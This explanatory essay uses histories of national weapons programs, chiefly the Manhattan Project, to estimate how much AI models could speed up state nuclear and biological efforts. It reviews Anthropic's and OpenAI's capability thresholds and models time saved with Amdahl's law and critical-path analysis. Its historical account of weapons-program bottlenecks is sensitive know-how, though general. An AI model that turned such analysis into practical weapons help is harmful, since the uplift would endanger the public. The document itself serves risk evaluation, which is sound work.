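# Histories of national weapons programs as baselines for estimating AI acceleration

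## Why AI thresholds need a record of how long weapons programs take

A national weapons program is a government's organised effort to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, usually in secret and over many years. Historians, defectors and international inspectors have helped create a detailed public record of when a few of these programs began, how many people and how much money each had, what delayed it, and when (or whether) it produced a weapon. Companies that build large AI models can now use that record when they apply their safety policies. These policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards, and some of the thresholds concern help to weapons programs. To apply one of these, a company has to estimate how much faster or better a program would go with the model than without it.

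The direct way to measure how much an AI model speeds up a weapons program would be to give the same orders to the weapons laboratories of two similar states, give the model to only one, and compare their progress. Nobody can run that experiment. Governments also classify the knowledge an outsider would need to judge a model's advice, and most people who have it aren't allowed to share it. Developers therefore test their models on harmless substitute tasks and ask experts for their opinions. Someone then has to decide what the results mean for a kind of program that no tester has ever observed.

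### The wording of one threshold, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's post about its 2026 rewrite of the policy, describes the idea behind the policy as an if-then commitment, in which stricter safeguards follow if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous ability.

On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made help to states a separate threshold, called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model would cross it if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that had their own expert teams. Anthropic's examples of such uplift were new weapons designs, "substantially accelerating existing processes", and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic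 did not quantify "substantially". An appendix gave a working definition, in which a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" comes to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team", but this provided no measure for nuclear programs, which the threshold also covered.

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes a similar threshold from later that year, which a model crosses if it brings a state's "second-tier" biological program up to the standard of the best. Applying that threshold requires some idea of what a second-tier program looks like and what keeps it out of the first tier.

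Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) excluded state-sponsored hackers who specifically target Anthropic from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The company's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Anthropic therefore based its decision about how heavily to guard the model against theft partly on the belief that the model adds little to what a state can already do.

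Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, 2026, replaces the CBRN-4 threshold with one that does not mention "state programs". The new threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons, and a model crosses it if it can "significantly help threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" to make and use weapons with potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". In 2025 Anthropic expected a model that crossed the CBRN-4 threshold to need a new and higher tier of safeguards, ASL-4. It now promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, over a wider set of uses, and lists the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone.

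Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic (2026) changed the threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold, called CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the primary barrier to developing such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team with the model could do from start to finish what would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps this text and gives rough figures in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas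 in February it had to be far greater.

Anthropic regards the May revision as a clarification. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' published terms, quotes Anthropic as saying that its earlier arguments for why a model fell short would work just as well under the new definition. ConductAtlas adds that outside reviewers might disagree, and they would have some grounds to do so. In June, in the system card *Claude Fable 5* (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but also wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, that sounds like a model at or near the threshold, unless the help stopped short of weapons on the scale that the wording required. The same statement is compatible with a clear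 "no" under the May wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist it lacks.

The thresholds still cover state programs, but only by implication, since a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could work for a ministry or for a terrorist group. The table of thresholds has no row for nuclear weapons. The closest is a threshold for models that could replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and "weapons development". Anthropic wants the safeguards at that level to hold even against users backed by top-tier states, but for now it evaluates only AI research under that threshold. No threshold that the company currently tests under this policy therefore covers a government trying to build a nuclear weapon.

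OpenAI set somewhat different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "Critical", the upper level for biology and chemistry, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the laboratory work without human intervention once connected to equipment. This framework also refers to experts and does not mention states. OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological risks among the areas for further research and set no threshold for them.

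### The latest finding

In Anthropic's judgement, no Claude model has crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, was published on September 1 and places the model below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion because the model had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released its newest model, Mythos 5.2, on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model does not trigger the threshold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

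Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but is unhappy with how the company reached it. "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold," he writes. The evidence is also slow and expensive to gather. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the public evidence for the September verdict depends on human-intensive evaluations.

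Another difficulty is that the definition rests on an empirical claim about what holds weapons programs back. In the September 1 card, Anthropic calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". This may be right for novel weapons, which few of the documented programs attempted. But if past programs with plenty of talent still took a decade, or failed, because they could not get materials or because their managers were feuding, then a model that replaces the talent would save them less time than the threshold suggests.

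### Faster than what?

*Uplift* is the improvement an AI system gives an actor over what the actor could do with its other available means. *Acceleration* is uplift measured as calendar time saved between the decision to build a weapon and a usable weapon. It is measured against a *baseline*, the time the program would take without the AI system.

An exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, shows how little a speed-up means without one. Teams worked on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. If the teams used the 16 hours that the exercise seems to have allowed, the model made them about seven times faster. Set the same saving of 13 days against a program of five years, at 250 working days a year, and it comes to about one percent. Neither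 figure is the acceleration of a program. If a program consists mostly of tasks like this one, done one after another, the truth lies nearer the first figure; if it consists mostly of building plant and waiting for equipment, nearer the second. (Nor were the submissions close to usable: no report in the series has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.)

Anthropic once specified most of a baseline for novices. Its 2025 threshold for people with only a basic technical education compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding, no special expertise and up to one year. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison "is hard to make in practice". The threshold for states had no equivalent baseline; it mentioned "accelerating existing processes" without specifying how fast those processes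 run. The current text specifies the AI models of 2023 as the tools to compare against, but still gives no length of time.

Anthropic has found acceleration hard to measure even in AI research, where it can observe its own staff at work. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has revised that definition repeatedly since, and now says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two of the difficulties also apply to weapons programs. One is that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since other inputs may limit it. The other is choosing what to compare progress against. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that its threshold is not crossed if AI only maintains the old pace of progress when it would otherwise have slowed badly.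 For a weapons program, that effect must count, because the baseline is the same program without the model rather than the program's own past.

A state also starts with more than a novice does. A novice lacks nearly everything, so good instruction could turn no chance into some chance. A state has trained scientists, a budget, laboratories and years to spend, and its "other available means" include hiring foreign specialists, buying equipment abroad and spying. If its own staff could have answered a question in a week, the model saves a week. But models don't necessarily matter less to states, because a state can act on advice that a novice lacks the means to use, and a single answer may matter a great deal if a thousand employees are waiting for it. Judging which situation is typical requires knowing how programs spend their time.

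Acceleration is the wrong measure for some programs. If a program would never have finished without help, it has no finishing date to bring forward, and the uplift is the increase in its chance of success. The method for converting a particular delay into time saved has to allow for such cases.

### Terms, stages and cases

*Explicit knowledge* can be written down and sent to someone else, as in a report, a drawing, or a set of measurements. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people and teams have but written instructions can't fully convey, such as an experienced technician's sense that a run is going wrong. A model that answers in text most directly supplies explicit knowledge. Much of the CB-2 threshold concerns how far the model can also substitute for tacit knowledge.

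A nuclear program starts with a political decision and an organisation. It then has to obtain *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. During or after that work, the program designs and builds the weapon, perhaps tests it, and fits it to an aircraft or missile.

A biological program also begins with a decision and an organisation. It then has to obtain a disease-causing organism or toxin, produce it in quantity, and turn it into something that survives storage and use. Testing and a means of delivery follow. A biological program needs a smaller industrial plant than a nuclear one, and much of that plant has civilian uses, so the difficulty is usually thought to lie more in skill and less in material than it does for a nuclear program.

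Five cases supply most of the evidence:

- The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort of 1942 to 1945, built the first nuclear weapons while its scientists were still working out whether and how they could.
- Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation founded in the 1970s, pursued biological weapons with very large resources.
- Iraq, before the Gulf War of 1991, ran nuclear, biological and chemical programs under one government.
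- South Africa built six nuclear weapons with a small workforce and later dismantled them, while its chemical and biological program, Project Coast, achieved much less.
- The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which is as close as history comes to the experiment that nobody can run.

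## How a delay is classified and converted into time saved

Histories of weapons programs usually date a delay and give a reason for it, but the reason seldom shows whether better knowledge would have helped. Suppose a plant stood idle for two years because the engineers couldn't get it to run. They may not have understood the fault, they may have been waiting for a part, or the one person who understood the equipment may have been in prison. To separate these cases, we can ask how much sooner the program would have finished if someone had told the staff the answer on the day they met the problem.

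The reply is a length of time. If the answer would have saved eighteen months of a two-year delay, then eighteen months are knowledge-limited delay and the other six have some other cause. "Finished" refers to the whole program, so a problem that occupied one team for two years did not delay the program if everyone else was waiting for a building anyway. The words "on the day they met the problem" slightly understate how much time an adviser with foresight could save, since that adviser might have warned the staff a year earlier. Without those words, though, hindsight would make nearly every delay look avoidable.

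For a program that never produced a weapon, the estimate is a change in its chance of success, for example from one in ten to three in ten within fifteen years. A change in probability can't be added to years saved, so it needs its own column. When a war or a new government cut a program short, any estimate of time saved depends on a guess about when the program would otherwise have ended.

### Kinds of missing knowledge

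Facts of nature, such as whether a reaction will sustain itself or how a material behaves, are the easiest kind of missing knowledge to supply, because someone who knows them can put them in a sentence or a table. Pioneers lose a lot of time finding these facts, but their successors lose much less because the pioneers' results get out. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) write that the basics of designing a simple fission weapon are "now well known and publicly available", and conclude that the main difficulty is getting the fissile material. If they are right, an AI model has few such facts left to offer a country's first nuclear program. A program attempting a novel biological weapon may still lack many of the facts it needs.

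A program may instead have no basis for choosing among several methods that could get it to the same point. It might build a plant for one, abandon it after three years, and start on the next. Those three years look like construction in the records, but they count as knowledge-limited because an adviser who could have named the right method at the start would have saved them. The right method also varies by country because it depends on what local industry can make. Rich programs often avoid the delay by paying to pursue several methods at once.

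Faults are harder to fix from a distance. The staff know what they are trying to do, but the equipment breaks or the product comes out wrong, and they have to find out why. An adviser can only help if someone describes the fault accurately, and people who don't understand a fault often describe the wrong thing. If the repair requires a new component, the delay is material-limited from the day the staff know which component they need.

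The test is hard to apply to hands-on skill, because people can't acquire it just by being told. An alternative is to ask how much sooner the program would have finished with an experienced practitioner working beside the staff, but such a person can give more help than an AI model that answers in text. A delay of this kind therefore needs two estimates, one of the time good written advice would have saved and one of the time an experienced colleague would have saved.

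An answer would not have shortened material-limited or organisational delays. In a material-limited delay, the program's staff know what to do but are waiting for ore, machines, or a finished plant. In an organisational delay, the program may have both the knowledge and the materials, but ministries are fighting over it, secrecy keeps one team from learning what another has found, or its best people have left. *The puzzle of declining nuclear weapons project efficiency*, a chapter by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, treats nuclear achievement as "as much about politics as it is about engineering" and holds that states can unintentionally thwart their own nuclear ambitions. Good management is sometimes a kind of knowledge that an adviser could supply. But if the trouble comes from a minister who ignores his scientists, he may ignore the adviser too.

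### One delay, several causes

The best-known setback of the Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to classify a delay. In 1944 Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, found that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the design it had been preparing. It abandoned that design in July and reorganised in August around a more difficult one.

The laboratory lacked a fact of nature because it lacked material. Nobody could measure the troublesome property in reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some, and the first samples reached the laboratory only that spring. The remedy was partly organisational, since the laboratory had to break up groups and move people to a project that had until then been a sideline. The new design then raised new problems, which took many more months of research.

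If someone had told the laboratory which design would work when it opened in 1943, its staff could have concentrated on that design a year earlier. The weapon would not necessarily have come a year earlier, because plutonium did not begin to arrive in quantity until 1945, and a design finished in 1944 would have had to wait for it. A historian who counts the whole setback as knowledge-limited delay will overstate the time saved by knowing the right design, perhaps by a lot.

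When missing knowledge and late materials both delayed a program, it is safer to credit knowledge only with the time it would have saved alone, and to record separately the time it would have saved if the materials had also come sooner. Otherwise the estimate counts the same year twice, once under each cause.

### Work done in sequence

Once the delays of a program are sorted, simple arithmetic converts them into time saved, provided that each task starts when the one before it ends. Let *T* be the baseline, *k* the share of it that is knowledge-limited, and *s* the speedup that the AI system gives on that share. The new duration is

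T′ = T[(1 − k) + k/s]

The first term is the part of the program the AI system doesn't affect, and the second is the part it shortens. For a 10-year program with *k* = 0.3 and *s* = 5, seven years are unchanged and the other three shrink to 0.6, for a total of 7.6 years. A larger speedup can't bring the total below seven years.

The test described above corresponds to an infinite speedup, because it assumes that someone supplies the right answer at once. It therefore gives *k*, and *s* is a discount for the fact that a real adviser is slower and sometimes wrong. In most cases *k* matters more:

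| Knowledge-limited share (*k*) | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 9.2 years | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 8.5 years | 7.6 years | 7 years |
| 0.6 | 7 years | 5.2 years | 4 years |

A model that doubles the pace of a program with *k* = 0.6 saves as much time as a perfect oracle does with *k* = 0.3. This helps anyone working from history, because the records provide evidence about *k* but not about how fast a future model will be.

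Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs on more processors. Several writers have recently applied it to AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives an example where a twentyfold improvement at one stage makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. The formula gives this result when that stage takes up a fifth of the original time.

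*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies separate speedups to mental and physical work. Its hypothetical project takes 36 months, with 24 spent on thinking, analysis and writing and 12 on experiments. Three of the experimental months cannot be shortened because cells and animals need time to grow. If AI makes the mental work 100 times faster but laboratory work does not speed up, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also make the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, and the share spent waiting for cells and animals to grow rises from 8 to 83 percent.

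Hebenstreit and colleagues took those factors from the upper range of published reports, which mostly concern single tasks. One AI agent, for example, needed five minutes for a genetic analysis that takes specialist facilities 10 to 12 hours. They warn against reading such figures as reductions in the length of a project. They also showed their factors to eight senior researchers in biomedicine, seven of whom thought 25 too high for carrying out experiments. All seven who gave an opinion on experimental design thought 100 too high. Eight people are a small sample on which to base a forecast, and AI models have improved since they were asked in 2025. But their doubts about *s* don't affect the minimum length of a project, which depends only on *k*.

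The proportions in that example don't carry over to weapons. The eight researchers reported that mental work took up 73 percent of their projects, but that figure includes months of peer review. A secret weapons program skips peer review, and a nuclear program also has to build factories.

The formula also assumes that staff and money freed from one task don't help with the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how much a bad result on one task holds back the rest. Amdahl's law is the special case where bottlenecks have a particular strength, and Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the median is close to that strength.

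If machines account for a third of a laboratory's spending and become infinitely productive, progress in Jones's model becomes 2.25 times faster. The simple formula gives 1.5 times for removing a third of the work. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory can also move the money it spent on the machines' tasks to the people doing everything else, which makes their work 1.5 times faster too. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the other half need microscopes or particle accelerators, the total gain falls to 1.44 times. A program could therefore take less than the seven-year floor if it can use its savings on knowledge work to speed up construction, which depends on the particular program.

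Better knowledge can also make physical work unnecessary, as when a good calculation replaces a series of trials, and *k* has to include those trials even though they are not desk work. However, a program's leaders may not want to finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint: people given more computing power often take on more work in the same time. A weapons program could likewise use a model to attempt a better weapon by the same date, which would be uplift without acceleration.

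### Work done in parallel

Real programs do many things at once, so the share of all work that is knowledge-limited is a poor guide to the time saved. A hypothetical project might have two teams working in parallel. One produces the material, which takes eight years, including three of knowledge work. The other designs the weapon, which takes five years, all of it knowledge work. Once both finish, combining the results takes one more year, which no knowledge can shorten. The project takes nine years because the critical path runs through the material.

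| Knowledge work sped up | Material | Design | Integration | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 5 years | 1 year | 9 years |
| Design only, threefold | 8 years | 1.7 years | 1 year | 9 years |
| All, threefold | 6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| All, instant | 5 years | none | 1 year | 6 years |

Tripling the designers' speed saves more than three years of their time but doesn't shorten the project, because they finish early and then wait. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes the same effect in chip design, where producing drafts faster may make no difference if drafts were already waiting for review.

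A threefold speedup in knowledge work would shorten this project from nine years to seven. The sequential formula gives this result when *k* is knowledge work's share of the critical path, which is three years out of nine. Using its share of all work, which is eight years out of 14 (57 percent), would give 5.6 years, which is too low.

Even that correction fails once the critical path moves. Suppose the design takes seven years instead of five, all of it knowledge work, and the whole project still takes nine. Instant answers for the material team would now save only one year, because the project would soon be waiting for the designers. Instant answers for the designers alone would save nothing, but instant answers for both teams would save three years. A historian who tested each delay separately and added up the results would get one year, which greatly underestimates the time saved by a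 model that can help with everything. The test therefore has to be applied to all the knowledge-limited delays together, as well as to each delay separately.

### A first nuclear weapon as an industrial project

Few published studies work through a whole weapons program in this way. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) does so for a state that wants a first small batch of nuclear weapons. It treats the program as an ordinary industrial project and estimates the time, staff, energy and money that each task would need at a normal and at a hurried pace. It then uses standard project-management tools to find the earliest completion date at two levels of resources.

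With unlimited resources and no outside interference, the imaginary project takes 260 weeks, or about five years, according to a 2009 paper in which Brown and the same four colleagues reused the scenario. In Jones's terms, the program soon runs out of ways to turn money into speed, because every task has a minimum duration that no budget can reduce. A budget of $380 million is already enough to finish in 260 weeks, and another $100 million saves no time.

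A state that buys its fissile material still needs 208 weeks, which saves only one year in five, even though producing the material is supposed to be the hard part. About two thirds of the 208 weeks go into preparing the facilities that will use the material. A state making its own would prepare them during production, so skipping production removes one long path but leaves another that is only slightly shorter.

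The 2009 paper is mainly about slowing such a project down, an idea Skroch (2004) had developed in a master's thesis, *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*. One government chooses which tasks to delay, by embargo, sabotage or bombing, and the other sees what has happened and replans. Two well-chosen delays stretch the project from 260 weeks to 348. If the state fails to notice them and keeps to its old plan, the project takes 356 weeks. The state therefore saves eight weeks by knowing exactly what its opponent has done and being free to change methods and reallocate its whole budget. With two delays in force, the extra $100 million does save time, but only about ten weeks.

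Brown and colleagues show that the best tasks to delay need not lie on the critical path, though military planners who saw this work tended to assume they did. In the paper's small example, delaying any one critical task holds up the project by two weeks, but a task with two weeks to spare can be delayed by six, which holds up the project by four. Speeding up a task that already has time to spare, however, never brings the finish forward, so when an AI model speeds up all of a program's tasks evenly, much of that help does not shorten the program.

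All these figures assume a capable hypothetical state with commercial reactors, modern research universities, a modern chemical industry and its own uranium. Its managers know every task in advance and, in the researchers' view, will "surely" use modern planning techniques. The model doesn't allow for events such as building the wrong plant first or a minister dismissing the chief scientist, so it omits much of the knowledge-limited delay and nearly all of the organisational delay common in the histories. Five years is therefore closer to the time a program with good advice from the start would take than to the baseline for a typical one. AI might reduce the time further, because the estimate still includes engineering work at human speed.

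The figures also assume average luck. A project that depends on several parallel paths finishes early only if all of them do, and a delay on any one can hold it up. Suppose two paths are each equally likely to take four years or six, independently of each other. Each takes five years on average, but the project takes four only if both do, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it takes six, so the project takes five and a half years on average.

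*Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a later thesis, uses simulation to account for luck, which produces a range of finishing dates instead of a single one. Someone must still supply the network of tasks and an estimate of how long each takes, and a program that is working out its tasks as it goes has neither. The thesis checks the method against the Manhattan Project and the Pakistani and South African programs, and finds that A.Q. Khan changed Pakistan's route to the bomb but that his effect on the time it took "may have been minimal". This finding bears on the value of stolen knowledge, but it depends on the analyst's estimate of how long Pakistan would have needed without him.

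## The Manhattan Project: a program that had to discover as well as build

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to establish facts that a later program could look up, and its engineers had to design factories before the results they relied on were final. If missing knowledge ever held a nuclear program back, we should see the effect in this one.

### Where to start the clock

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei can split, a process physicists soon called fission. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and the government made its first outlay, $6,000, the following February. On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without asking him again.

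The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942. On September 17 it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on building the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort, and on December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in spring 1943. The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944. On July 16, 1945, Los Alamos carried out the Trinity test, detonating a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert.

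| Starting point | Time to the Trinity test |
|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Uranium Committee, October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| Roosevelt approves a study of the bomb, October 1941 | 3 years 9 months |
| Groves takes charge, September 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

A baseline is supposed to start with the decision to build a weapon, but Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, writes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project". The order of October 1941 was to find out whether a bomb could be built, and the order to build one came in December 1942. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) starts from the discovery of fission instead and counts six and a half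 years: half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The last three years cost more than a hundred times as much as the three before. Saving one year would shorten the program by 15 percent if it is counted from the discovery of fission, and by 39 percent if it is counted from the December 1942 order.

Ignorance was one of two causes of the slow early years. According to Ord, the Americans spent two years considering a kind of uranium bomb that could not have worked, and a scientific review in May 1941 gave Bush no firm date for a bomb, except that it would not come before 1945. That July, Britain's MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years.

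The other cause was organisational. The answer did not reach everyone who needed it. In Ord's account, Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, had to fly to the United States and tell the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence in person. Gosling gives Bush more credit, since Bush saw a draft in July and took the findings to Roosevelt in October. In both accounts, the report's correct answer sped up the program only after it reached people who could get the president's attention.

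### People, money and time

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to personnel figures from the Army's history of the project, which the historian Alex Wellerstein has published. That figure counts only contractors' employees at that time, and turnover was high. At Hanford, a fifth of construction workers left in an average month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) therefore estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos and its associated sites had a couple of thousand at most.

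The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Gosling puts the cost at about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war". But the monthly figures from the commission's history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, do not reach that total until the end of 1946.

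Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, accounted for $1,188 million, or 63 percent, of the spending in the Brookings figures. Hanford, which made plutonium, accounted for 21 percent. Los Alamos received $74 million, or 4 percent, and other research and development received about the same.

Production took five sixths of the money and weapon design took 4 percent, but these figures don't measure each one's share of the problem. The sites worked at the same time, and Los Alamos needed more than two years to spend its 4 percent. The accounts don't show which site was delaying the others.

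Spending is also a poor measure of some kinds of difficulty. Ord distinguishes "insight", where talented people make sudden progress, from "grind", the steady progress that money and lower-skilled labour can produce. All scientific work took about 8 percent of the budget, but the supply of first-rate scientists was nearly fixed during the war, so a larger budget would not have added many.

The two weapons show how loosely cost and time are connected. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, yet the United States dropped the two bombs on Japan three days apart. He attributes this partly to coincidence and partly to good scheduling. The attack dates make the finish look closer than it was, because the plutonium design had passed its test three weeks before the uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, but even three weeks is a small gap given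 the difference in cost.

### How much three setbacks delayed the bomb

After its first plutonium bomb design failed, Los Alamos spent a year developing and testing another. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that reactor-made plutonium might not suit the first design, but the pilot reactor that confirmed this did not start until November 1943. The laboratory abandoned the design on July 17, 1944, approved a new one in March 1945 and tested it on July 16, 1945.

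The finishing date moved much less than that. In December 1942, Bush thought bombs would be possible in the first half of 1945. Three weeks after the change of design, Groves told the Army's chief of staff to expect weapons of the new type in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. They came slightly later. Plutonium began to reach Los Alamos in quantity only in May 1945, so even if the new design had already been ready, the test could have taken place at most about two and a half months earlier.

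Even this assumes that the program would have used the warning well. Ord suggests that if the scientists had fully understood the problem at the start, they might have given up on plutonium, because the alternative design looked so difficult. By the time they discovered the problem, they had committed to Hanford and a few of them had begun work on the alternative.

The setback at Hanford was shorter. On September 27, 1944, the new reactor ran well for a few hours and then began to lose power. It stopped the next evening, started again the morning after, and faded a second time. The reaction was creating a by-product that absorbed the neutrons it needed to continue. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had given the reactor a lot of spare capacity, over the objections of scientists who thought this too cautious. That capacity was enough to overcome the effect.

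The operators removed the first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, less than three months after the failed start. That period included diagnosing the fault, fixing it and running the reactor normally, so advance warning would have saved only part of it, probably some weeks. Losing those weeks may well have delayed the finishing date, because plutonium was scarce the following spring. Without DuPont's margin, the same gap in knowledge could have caused a much longer delay, because even after the staff understood the fault, they would have had to alter or replace a reactor that was too radioactive for much of it to be repaired.

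Gaseous diffusion, one of the methods for enriching uranium, caused problems for nearly three years. It depends on a porous barrier, which looked so hard to make in the first half of 1942 that the method lost priority. A review committee restored it to first place that winter. In September 1943 workers began constructing a half-mile-long building for the process, although its central component, the barrier, did not yet exist. Groves ordered a crash program to produce it. The plant, with its barriers installed, reached its final leak tests only in the winter of 1944 to 1945.

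The staff knew what the barrier had to do but could not manufacture it reliably. They lacked something closer to tacit knowledge than to a fact, so an experienced colleague would probably have saved them more time than a written answer.

It is uncertain how much this trouble delayed the bomb, because Groves expanded other ways of enriching uranium. He doubled the size of a second plant, which used an electromagnetic method, and in 1944 he added a third, which used a process the Navy had developed. Roosevelt had ordered the Army to keep the Navy out of the project, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work until J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to him about it that April. Bush and his deputy had considered the same process in 1942 and judged it too slow. With the plants working in combination, the uranium bomb was ready for use on August 6, 1945, within a week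 of the date Groves had given a year earlier. But in 1942 some of the program's leaders had hoped for a uranium bomb in 1944, and a working barrier might have brought them closer to that date.

### Several routes at once

In May 1942, the scientists in charge had four candidate methods for producing fissile material and could not tell which was best. They recommended preparing all four for full production. That November, Groves and his committees dropped one, the centrifuge, and moved the other three to full-scale plants, mostly without building pilot plants first. Groves told the reactor designers that wrong decisions were better than none and that time was worth more than money.

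Suppose a program has three possible routes, each with an independent, even chance of working, and testing each one takes two years. If it tries all three at once, it has a seven in eight chance of finding a working route within two years. If it tries them one at a time, it needs up to six years to reach the same odds. The parallel program may spend three times as much, but nobody has to know in advance which route will work. An adviser who did know could save the parallel program a lot of money but much less time.

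Pursuing several routes at once protects a program only if the routes fail for different reasons. The Manhattan Project's three enrichment methods gave it no protection against underestimating how much fissile material a bomb would need, because a higher requirement meant needing more from each method. In the autumn of 1942 Oppenheimer's theorists doubled their estimate of that amount, and in July 1943 Los Alamos warned that the requirement was three times what earlier estimates had indicated.

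The program also dropped the centrifuge, which was a good option. Ord, drawing on the work of R. Scott Kemp, writes that small teams made it work after the war and that it became about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and kept adjusting it instead of reconsidering it.

The Manhattan Project took 133 weeks from the approval of full-scale plants to Trinity, while the hypothetical state in Brown and colleagues' study needs 260 weeks to produce its first weapons, even though it knows every task in advance. Parallel routes and skipped pilot plants help to explain the difference. The two periods start at different stages, since the Americans had already done a lot of research by December 1942. But a wartime government with almost unlimited money can evidently make up for much of what it doesn't know, so the project's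 speed is a poor baseline for a state that has neither the money nor the urgency.

### The programs that failed

Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan also worked on nuclear weapons during the war. Ord treats these four efforts and the American one almost as a natural experiment. Germany started early, with a secret project in its war office by the spring of 1939. Its scientists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, and in April 1942 they got an encouraging reactor result three months before the Americans did. Ord also thinks Germany had enough industry for a bomb program, because it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

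German scientists measured early on whether graphite would work in reactors, wrongly concluded that it wouldn't, and never corrected the mistake. This left them dependent on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also kept using an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945. British scientists made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans pointed it out to them. Soviet physicists had published the correct result in a prominent journal in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed.

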